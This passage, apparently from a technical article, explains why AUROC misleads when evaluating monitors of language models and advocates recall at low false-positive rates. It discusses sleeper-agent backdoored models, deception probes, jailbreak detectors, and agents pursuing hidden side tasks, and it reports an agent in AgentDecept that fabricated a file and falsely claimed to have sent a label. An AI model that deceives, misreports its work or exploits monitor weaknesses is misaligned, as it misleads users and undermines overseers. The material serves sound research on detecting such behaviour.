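| 20% of negatives at the bottom, the rest at random | 0.60 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| Everything at random | 0.50 | 1% | 0.005 |

The partial AUC ranks the detectors correctly for a monitor that can tolerate few false alarms. But it requires choosing an FPR range, which many users of AUROC hoped to avoid. Some software also rescales it so that chance scores 0.5, and the detector that ranks 20% of the positives at the top then scores 0.60 again. Reports of a partial AUC therefore need to state both its range and its scale.

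A very high AUROC does guarantee something. If recall at an FPR of f is r, the curve must lose at least f × (1 − r) of the area, and so

recall at FPR f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees at least 80% recall at 5% FPR, but it doesn't guarantee any recall at 1% FPR. Guaranteeing 50% recall at 1% FPR requires an AUROC of 0.995, and guaranteeing the same recall at 0.1% FPR requires 0.9995. Real detectors usually do better than these minimums, but AUROC alone can't show by how much.

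### The sleeper-agent probes

A 2024 result from Anthropic shows the gap in practice. Anthropic's researchers had earlier built "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well under one condition and badly under another. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted a probe that could predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave.

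To build the probe, the researchers fed the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once answered "no" and once answered "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99%.

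A forum post titled *PSA* responded by asking anyone who presents a detector of misalignment to report recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A reply supplied those figures for the post's main probe:

| FPR | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 96.8% |

At 1% FPR the probe's detection rate is good and far above the guaranteed minimum, but at 0.1% it misses three-quarters of the prompts that would trigger bad behaviour. A developer who could tolerate only one false alarm per thousand benign prompts could not have learned this from the AUROC.

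Another of Anthropic's results is a reason for caution about high AUROCs in general. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The two kinds of coding prompt differed so much in the activations that a random direction could separate them by chance. The researchers suggested that this large difference might be a by-product of how they trained the sleeper agents. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own could be harder to catch.

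### Log-log plots and their origin in privacy research

The forum post also recommended plotting ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. On linear axes, FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width. On a logarithmic axis, each factor of ten gets the same width, so 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as 10% to 100%. Chance performance is still a straight diagonal, and a detector that catches nothing at low FPRs has no curve there.

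Both requests came from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. Such an attack violates privacy if it identifies a few people with confidence, even if it's no better than chance on everyone else. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous, and its AUROC would be 0.5005, barely above chance.

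Their real example is an attack that labels an input a member when the model's error on it is small. On an image classifier, its balanced accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members, and at 0.1% FPR its recall was zero. The 1% with the largest errors were all non-members, as the attack predicted. Its above-chance accuracy came from identifying non-members, much like the imaginary detector that can only clear harmless cases.

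Carlini and colleagues object that AUROC averages over false-positive rates that no attacker could use. The half of the plot above 50% FPR always contributes at least half of the area. They recommend showing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes and summarizing it with recall at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. By 2025, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), researchers usually assessed these attacks by recall at a low FPR. AUROC is still in use, as in the 2026 code-model contest, because a contest needs one number and researchers have not settled on an FPR.

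### Jailbreak detectors with high AUROC and low recall

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether the same problem affects jailbreak detection. They ran five detectors, four of which use a model's internal signals, on twelve families of attack. They set thresholds on ordinary user prompts to target false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

The detector MTK compares, across layers, where a prompt's internal representation falls among those of known benign and malicious prompts. The SAA attack family appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With Llama 2 as the monitored model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA but caught 11.4% of the prompts at the 5% setting. With Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%.

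These recalls are far lower than one would expect from the AUROCs. If scores in both classes followed normal distributions with the same spread, AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.918 would correspond to recalls of about 72% and 63% at 5% FPR. But the scores for SAA on Llama 2 were bunched just below the threshold, so when Tehabsim and colleagues let the FPR rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall went from 11.4% to 100%. This is close to the imaginary detector with an AUROC of 0.99, except that recall jumps at an FPR of 7% instead of 1%.

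Averaging over all twelve families on Llama 2 gives this comparison:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

Windowed perplexity, the detector that uses no internal signals, measures how unlikely a stretch of text is under a language model. Its AUROC is close to chance, yet at the 1% setting it catches more attacks than MTK and raises fewer false alarms in practice (0.6% of benign prompts against 1.4%). This is because some attacks, including SAA, contain strings that look like gibberish, which it detects perfectly, while others are in fluent prose, on which it does badly. It resembles the detector that ranks 20% of positives on top, and someone selecting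 detectors by AUROC would have rejected it first.

Across all four monitored models, the highest average recall of any internal detector at a 1% false positive rate was 41.6%, from a linear probe on Llama 3. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, also on Llama 3, but its recall at the same false positive rate was 17.4%.

Deception probes can also rank differently by AUROC than by the share of lies they catch at a fixed false positive rate. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several directions in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One direction, derived from the model playing deceptive and honest characters, had an average AUROC of 0.899 over five datasets. Adding a direction for what the model knows raised it to 0.906, a difference within the margin of error. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the first direction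 alone caught 47% of the lies and the combination caught 38%.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

AUROC can also be high when a detector works badly because its threshold is in the wrong place. In the same study, a probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The probe flagged none of the 139 lies because they all scored below its threshold. That threshold came from a different dataset, where it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

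Suppose that lies score 0.3 and honest answers 0.1 in one dataset, while in another lies score 0.8 and honest answers 0.6. The AUROC is 1 in each, but no single threshold separates lies from honest answers in both, because the honest answers in the second dataset outscore the lies in the first. Pooling the two datasets in equal parts gives an AUROC of 0.75. Studies that average AUROC over datasets calculate it within each one, so they never compare lies in one dataset with honest answers in another. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024), a summary by Cambridge's mathematics-for-healthcare group, CMIH, makes the related point that reporting AUROC alone hides shifts between validation and test data.

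The dataset of denials also shows that 0.5 isn't always the right baseline for a probe. Al Zami and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions on it, and the top 2.5% scored above 0.926, largely because wording alone mostly separates the dataset's lies from its honest answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.936 is barely above that cutoff.

The difference between ranking and deciding mattered in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 lie-detection contest with 19 teams. Entries had to give each transcript a score and a separate yes-or-no decision. For the first three weeks, the public leaderboard used balanced accuracy, which depends on the decisions. It then switched to AUROC, which depends on the scores, according to EleutherAI (2026), a research group that competed. The organisers' page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), had announced before the start that average AUROC on hidden test sets would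 determine the final ranking, so the switch made the leaderboard use the same metric.

Some of the contest's baseline detectors score very differently on the two measures. The following results are for Qwen models on Iris, the easier of the two validation sets. The mean probe averages activations over the response, the follow-up probe uses activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, and the judge is a smaller language model that reads the transcript.

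| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy guaranteed at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.93 |
| "dyl" probe | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.73 |
| Language-model judge | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.87 |
| EleutherAI's final white-box entry | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.94 |

The last column follows from the shape of the ROC curve. Balanced accuracy measures how far a point on the curve lies above the diagonal, and a curve that stays near the diagonal can't have much area beneath it. For a given AUROC, some threshold must reach a balanced accuracy of at least

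1 − √((1 − AUROC) / 2)

For the mean probe this is 0.84, so its scores could have supported much better decisions than the ones it made. The dyl probe's balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 is what we would expect if nearly all its scores fell on the same side of the threshold. Ranking entries by AUROC keeps a badly placed threshold from lowering a promising detector's rank, which is reasonable in a research contest. But anyone who used these detectors as submitted would get their decisions, not their scores.

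AUROC also made Iris look nearly solved. The judge's AUROC on Iris averaged 0.961 across three model families, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.821. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61 on Notus, the harder set. EleutherAI finished the validation phase with averages of 0.945 for detectors with access to a model's internals and 0.926 for those without. A team called SAIN overtook it on the last day with about 0.97 and 0.95.

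Scores on the hidden test sets were lower. Al Zami and colleagues recalculated the results over the eight of ten sets they could use, and the top entry with access to model internals averaged 0.868. The best score on each set ranged from 0.610, on transcripts of the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, to 0.992. No entry did much better than chance on the game, which a single average doesn't show.

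### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers who distrust AUROC on imbalanced data use the precision-recall curve instead, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under this curve, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. In the nine-answer example, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7 as the threshold passes each of the four lies, which gives an AUPRC of 0.83.

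Papers by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich (2006) and by Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier (2015) are the usual references for preferring precision-recall curves. Their central point is that when negatives are plentiful, a large change in the number of false alarms can barely change the FPR. Suppose a detector finds all 100 positives among 100,000 cases. If it also raises 100 false alarms, its FPR is 0.1% and half of its flags are correct. If it raises 1,000, only 9% of its flags are correct, but its FPR is still just 1% and its ROC curve looks almost the same on ordinary axes.

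McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the step from this observation to the claim that AUPRC is the better score for comparing models on imbalanced data. They start by writing both areas in terms of the FPR at a threshold t set to the score of a randomly drawn positive:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases that score above t]

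where p is the base rate. AUROC treats false positives at every threshold alike. AUPRC divides by the share of cases flagged, so false positives count for more at high thresholds, where the detector flags little.

Among the nine answers, the honest one at 0.70 wrongly outranks the lie at 0.60, and the honest one at 0.40 outranks the lie at 0.30. Swapping the scores in either pair corrects one of the 20 lie-honest pairs, which raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. Swapping the higher pair raises AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.89, while swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85.

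McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where missing a positive is very harmful, such as early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't an issue, as when a laboratory selects a few molecules for costly tests. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common mistaken citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who favoured using the precision-recall curve but did not say that its area should replace AUROC.

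The fairness objection to AUPRC applies when the base rate differs between groups. AUPRC gives more weight to improvements among high-scoring cases, which come mostly from the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups. The effect was weaker in real datasets, where base rates differed less. A harm classifier that serves several languages could have the same problem if harmful requests are more common in one of them.

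For a monitor that can flag only a small share of traffic, McDermott and colleagues' own criterion favours a score that stresses the top of the ranking. AUPRC does this, but how strongly depends on the base rate. The formulas give the following values for the imaginary detectors from earlier:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC at 50% positives | AUPRC at 1% | AUPRC at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
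| 20% of positives on top, the rest at random | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1% of negatives on top, then every positive | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

On a balanced test set, AUPRC and AUROC are both highest for the detector with 1% of negatives on top. At a base rate of 0.1%, AUPRC is highest for the detector with 20% of positives on top. As positives become rarer, AUPRC approaches the recall that a detector can reach with no false alarms. Class imbalance therefore matters when choosing between the two metrics, because it determines how much weight AUPRC gives to the top of the ranking. A balanced test set removes most of that weight, which is the main reason to use AUPRC for a detector of rare events.

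The table also shows why one can't compare AUPRCs from test sets with different base rates. A constant score gets an AUPRC of 0.50 on a balanced set, more than twice what the detector that ranks 20% of positives at the top gets when 1% of cases are positive. Carlini and colleagues preferred recall and FPR to precision and recall because precision depends on the base rate, and the share of members in a population is often unknown. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a protocol for testing detectors of attacks on language models, uses recall at 1% FPR and AUPRC as its two main measures, and it requires precision at the base rate expected in use before any claims about deployment. Readers can work out that precision and the AUPRC for any base rate from a published ROC curve, but not from a published AUPRC alone.

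## Setting a threshold and measuring recall at a low false-positive rate

To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), a researcher scores a set of benign cases, finds the threshold that flags 1% of them, and calculates the share of positives that score above it. With 1,000 benign cases, the threshold lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. If 60 of 80 lies score above it, recall at 1% FPR is 75%. For any target rate α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores, which means that a fraction 1 − α of them fall below it.

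Some studies set the threshold using benign cases from the test set itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect when an AI agent with access to computer tools starts working on a hidden side task. It sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of that detector's scores on the test's negative steps, so all detectors are compared fairly at the same FPR. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a language model that read the transcript. By AUROC, the study's best probe and best text monitor were only a point apart on one of its two benchmarks, at 98.7% and 97.7%.

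A developer has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives, so the benign cases used to set it must come from another source. The FPR on new data can then differ from the target, so the developer needs to measure it too. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets its threshold on 80,000 human-written documents and reports the resulting FPR on the human-written part of every test.

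### The Goldowsky-Dill probe and its replications

The probe recipe in the first section comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. The benign cases in such work usually come from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to deception.

Cooney, Africa and Irving re-implemented the method in *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the original paper. The original paper describes averaging the token scores within each response, then setting the threshold so that 1% of benign responses score above it. The code instead pools the token scores from all benign responses and sets the threshold at the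 99th percentile of that pool. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated by response, recall on the Roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The correction changed only the threshold. Recall fell, so the new threshold must be higher, and the old one presumably flagged more than 1% of benign responses. The 96% recall would then have been measured at an FPR above 1%.

Pooling tokens can make a threshold too low or too high. Suppose 980 benign replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and another 20 have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies supply only 100 of about 196,000 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is 0. A threshold there flags all 20 short replies, or 2% of all replies. Now suppose instead that 2% of the tokens in every reply score 5 and the rest score 0. Every reply's mean score is 0.1, but the 99th percentile of the pool is 5, so the detector flags nothing.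 Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the threshold in the released code was too low.

They do point out that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found the threshold unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in recall. The November 2026 results of Al Zami and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B show the same instability. They set thresholds to flag 1% of Alpaca responses and averaged recall over five datasets of lies. Their detectors included a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions and the persona direction from the previous section, which came from role-played characters.

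| Layer | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall | Persona direction: AUROC | Persona direction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.697 | 49% | 0.887 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.778 | 28% | 0.899 | 41% |
| 44 | 0.756 | 28% | 0.884 | 35% |

Between layers 20 and 40, the probe got better at ranking lies above honest answers, but its recall fell by 21 points. The persona direction's AUROC barely changed while its recall more than doubled.

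Recall also depends on how a detector turns token scores into one score for the response. At layer 40, Al Zami and colleagues got a recall of 41% from the persona direction when they averaged over tokens and 55% when they took the highest-scoring token. The AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.910, respectively.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also reproduced the Goldowsky-Dill probe. It used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and 1,000 Alpaca responses, and got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at 1% FPR on Roleplaying. The paper calls this a match with the original result. Nominally the same probe, on the same test and at the same FPR, therefore has published recalls of 96%, 86.7% and 73.2%. To compare another probe with it, a reader needs to know the layer, the training data and how the threshold was calculated.

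### AgentDecept and the unit of counting

The method was to count responses, but the released code counted tokens. An agent's work can be counted in more units, because an agent may take dozens of turns to finish one task. The full record of a task is called a trajectory.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a broken file or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another created a text file with the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

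A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done, and its verdicts served as labels for training probes. The probes didn't use the agents' own activations. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations at one layer. A trajectory's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The main probe looks for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim that the record contradicts. On trajectories from Gemini models it had an AUROC of 0.979, with these recalls:

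| Target FPR per turn | Trajectories caught (of 37) | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% | 9% to 34% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% | 41% to 71% |
| 5% | 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

The counts follow from the published recalls. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" for small samples. For a measured recall r on n positives, and with z = 1.96, it is

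(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even at the top of its recall interval, the probe misses about two-thirds of the falsifying trajectories at the 1% false-positive threshold. The intervals account for sampling variation in the 37 positives, but not for error in the threshold. That error could change recall substantially, because 14 of the 37 positives score between the 1% and 2% thresholds.

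Zhang and colleagues also tested a combined detector that adds probes for concealment and evasive wording to the falsification probe and raises an alarm if any of the three crosses its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.943, and it caught 7, 14 and 29 of 39 deceptive trajectories at the three settings. At the 5% setting, it caught fewer than the falsification probe alone. The combined detector must use a stricter threshold for that probe, because with the same threshold it would catch at least as many. The threshold is presumably stricter because false alarms from all three probes count toward the same limit.

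The FPRs in the table are per neutral turn, while the recalls are per trajectory. A detector that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the FPR is f per turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k turns is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Trajectories in AgentDecept average 16 turns. If the false-positive rate is 1% per turn and turns are independent, an honest 16-turn trajectory has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. That chance rises to 28% at a 2% rate and 56% at a 5% rate. A detector with perfect recall at "5% FPR" could therefore flag more than half of the honest trajectories.

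Turns in one trajectory resemble each other, however, so false alarms tend to cluster and fewer trajectories are affected. The AUROC limits how many. Rearranging the previous section's inequality between AUROC and recall gives an upper bound on the FPR f at which recall is r:

f ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − r)

If Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC over their 37 falsifying and 295 other trajectories, as their counts suggest, the FPR per trajectory is at most 2.6% (7 of 295) at the 1% setting and 4.9% (14 of 295) at the 2% setting. These rates are far lower than they would be if false positives occurred independently across turns. The probe may repeatedly flag the same few trajectories, or many of the flagged neutral turns may come from trajectories that also contain a falsehood. At the 5% setting, recall is 100%, so the formula gives no upper limit.

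Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids the problem. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that stops agents whose work is likely to fail. It sets the threshold using the highest score from each successful trajectory. A trajectory triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the resulting FPR is per trajectory, however much the steps depend on each other.

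Another option is to divide the allowance among the steps, so each of 16 turns could get 0.0625% to keep the FPR per trajectory at or below 1%. This also works, but it needs more benign data and sets the threshold higher than necessary when the turns are alike. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generators over 18 steps, calculates that a 5% rate requires at least 359 benign runs when the allowance is divided and 19 when the threshold comes from each run's maximum. The same formulas give 1,599 and 99 for 16 turns at 1%. These minimums guarantee the rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so the FPR at any one threshold can still exceed it.

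Hollinsworth and colleagues consistently count both recall and FPR per step. Because steps within an episode are alike, the researchers resample whole episodes when they calculate margins of error. Per-step rates understate both the chance of catching an agent at some point in an episode and the chance of raising a false alarm. On their second benchmark, which had long episodes, they had to ask the agent a more specific question (whether it had taken actions towards a hidden side task) to keep false positives down.

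### Which benign cases set the threshold

A threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca responses may flag far more or far fewer of the honest answers in a harder setting. Answers to ordinary instructions contain little that looks like deception, but honest answers about insider trading, or in a game that rewards bluffing, share many features with lies on the same subject.

Al Zami and colleagues measured the difference on the five datasets from Llama 3.3 70B. The knowledge direction in the table comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer. In the last column, each dataset has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its honest answers.

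| Detector | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies caught at 1% of own honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on instruction pairs | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Persona direction | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Persona and knowledge combined | 47% | 7% | 38% |

The knowledge direction has a nominal FPR of 1% and an actual FPR of 23%. The choice of benign cases also changes which detector looks best. With the Alpaca threshold, the combination catches more lies than the persona direction alone, but partly by flagging more than twice as many honest answers. When both flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the persona direction catches more lies, as the previous section reported.

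Two of the detectors catch more lies with the stricter-looking thresholds in the last column. This is possible because the Alpaca threshold is too low for some datasets and too high for others. On the false-denial dataset described earlier, it was so high that the probe flagged none of the lies. Cooney and colleagues also calibrate on Alpaca, and their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on models trained to lie, though its median AUROC was 0.75.

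Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer certain customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. They set their probe's threshold using a well-matched reference set, so that it flagged 2% of the model's honest denials of goals it did not have. At that threshold the probe caught 94% of the false denials. Setting such a threshold requires honest answers to the same kind of question from the same model. The researchers had these because they had chosen the hidden goal, but a developer who suspects an unknown goal would not know which denials were honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

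The FPR on a difficult subject can also vary greatly between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* applied probes to answers about topics that Chinese models are trained to censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. The probe for Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and 3% of the truthful ones.

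A threshold set for one false-positive rate (FPR) can produce a different rate on new data, even when the new cases are of the same general kind. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written web pages, tested an older detector, Fast-DetectGPT, at a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of human-written text. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 new human documents, or 0.28%. When the researchers loosened their own detector's threshold until it also flagged 21 documents, the two detectors had nearly the same recall, 61.2% and 60.3%. Comparing detectors at the same nominal FPR can therefore favour the one with the higher actual FPR.

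The right benign cases depend on how the detector will be used. A monitor that checks every message needs a sample of real traffic, with difficult cases in their natural proportion. An investigator who asks a model pointed questions about its goals needs honest answers to those same questions as the benign cases. Alpaca is a poor substitute for either, although it is easy to obtain and lets different studies use the same threshold rule.

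### How many benign cases a low rate needs

Suppose a detector's true FPR is f. The chance that it flags none of n independent benign cases is (1 − f)^n. If a test on n cases produces no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is the value of f at which that chance is 5%. This gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign cases, the upper bound on its false-positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n. With 100 benign cases, the FPR could still be 3%.

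Sadhuka and colleagues use the same formula to set the minimum number of benign trajectories for calibration. With fewer than that, their procedure sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm, because no finite threshold can guarantee the target false-positive rate with so little data. With exactly the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest benign score, so a single benign trajectory with an unusually high score can drastically reduce recall.

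*IdeaLens* follows a stricter rule and sets a threshold only at false-positive rates that should produce at least 25 false positives in the calibration data. The lowest such rate is about 0.03% for all 80,000 documents and 0.25% for a threshold specific to one of its eight formats, each with 10,000 documents.

| FPR | Benign cases needed if none is flagged | Benign cases needed to expect 25 false positives |
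|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 2,500,000 |

The number of flagged benign cases determines how precisely a threshold's FPR is known. A threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 benign cases has a measured FPR of 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 25 flagged cases at the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.5%. Someone who uses the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues to be 95% sure that the true FPR is at most 1% can flag only the 4 highest-scoring of 1,000 benign cases, and would lose some recall.

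The usual reference sets for deception probes are too small to set thresholds for false-positive rates much below 1%. Al Zami and colleagues used 2,000 Alpaca responses, so a threshold for 0.1% would depend on the two highest scores. A set of that size is far too small for the 0.001% rate that Carlini and colleagues suggested for privacy attacks.

Turns from the same conversation don't count as separate cases in these formulas. The 295 trajectories without falsification in AgentDecept contain roughly 4,700 turns if they are of average length. But even if a detector flagged none of those turns, the upper bound on its FPR per trajectory would be about 1%, because it is calculated from the 295 trajectories.

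A company with a popular chatbot can easily collect 300,000 replies, but it can't assume that they are all benign. At the rate that Williams and colleagues found for violent wrongdoing in ChatGPT, about 48 of them would be real positives. A threshold for an FPR of 0.001% should flag only about 3 of the benign replies. If the company treated every reply as benign, it would set the threshold far too high, because a good detector would give the real positives the highest scores. Someone therefore has to read the top-scoring replies and remove the positives before setting the threshold.

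Measuring recall takes fewer cases, but they have to be positives, which are harder to find. With 37 positives, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 385 positives, and they must resemble the positives that occur in actual use.

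## How rare events turn good detectors into mostly false alarms

The formula for precision from the first section is a form of Bayes' rule. With p for the base rate and TPR for recall, it is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When positives are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the second term in the denominator nearly equals the false-positive rate (FPR), while the numerator is at most p.

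Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations, 100 of them positive, with a detector that has 95% recall and a 1% FPR. It catches 95 of the positives but also flags 1% of the 999,900 negatives, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, a precision of 0.94%. An FPR of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms and raise the precision to about 49%.

| FPR | False alarms | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Precision at 100% recall |
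|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.50% | 0.94% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 83% | 90% | 91% |

Doubling recall from 50% to 100% at most doubles the precision. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by about 50. The reason is easier to see if one writes the rule as a ratio of true alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

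Doubling recall and halving the FPR have the same effect on this ratio. But recall can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 95% of positives can improve the ratio by only about 5% by raising recall, while the FPR can fall by a factor of 10 or 1,000. Half of the flags are right when the FPR is about p × recall, which is slightly less than one in 10,000 in the example. At that point, the detector is as accurate as always answering "no".

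People tend to judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

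### Intrusion alarms

Axelsson studied software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its FPR has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at the same FPR, 58% of the alarms are real, so a large loss of recall reduces the share of real alarms fairly little.

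If the FPR rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% at best. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the installation has 100,000 events a day and gets about 100 false alarms for its two real ones. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how well such software performs, and that one should compare the number of false alarms with the number of expected intrusions, not the number of harmless events.

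He compared this requirement with published test results and found that several systems had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he doubted that those results would carry over to real networks.

### Polygraph screening

The best-known table on the subject is in the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of whether government agencies should screen employees with lie detectors. The table describes a hypothetical case with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, which the Council thought was better than real polygraphs could achieve.

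| Threshold | Spies who fail the test (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate. A pass at this threshold is also weak evidence of innocence, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that someone who passes is "cleared".

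If the same polygraph is used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the test will be guilty, depending on the threshold. The Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per guilty person caught far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. It therefore warned that a test that works on suspects may not be worth using to screen employees.

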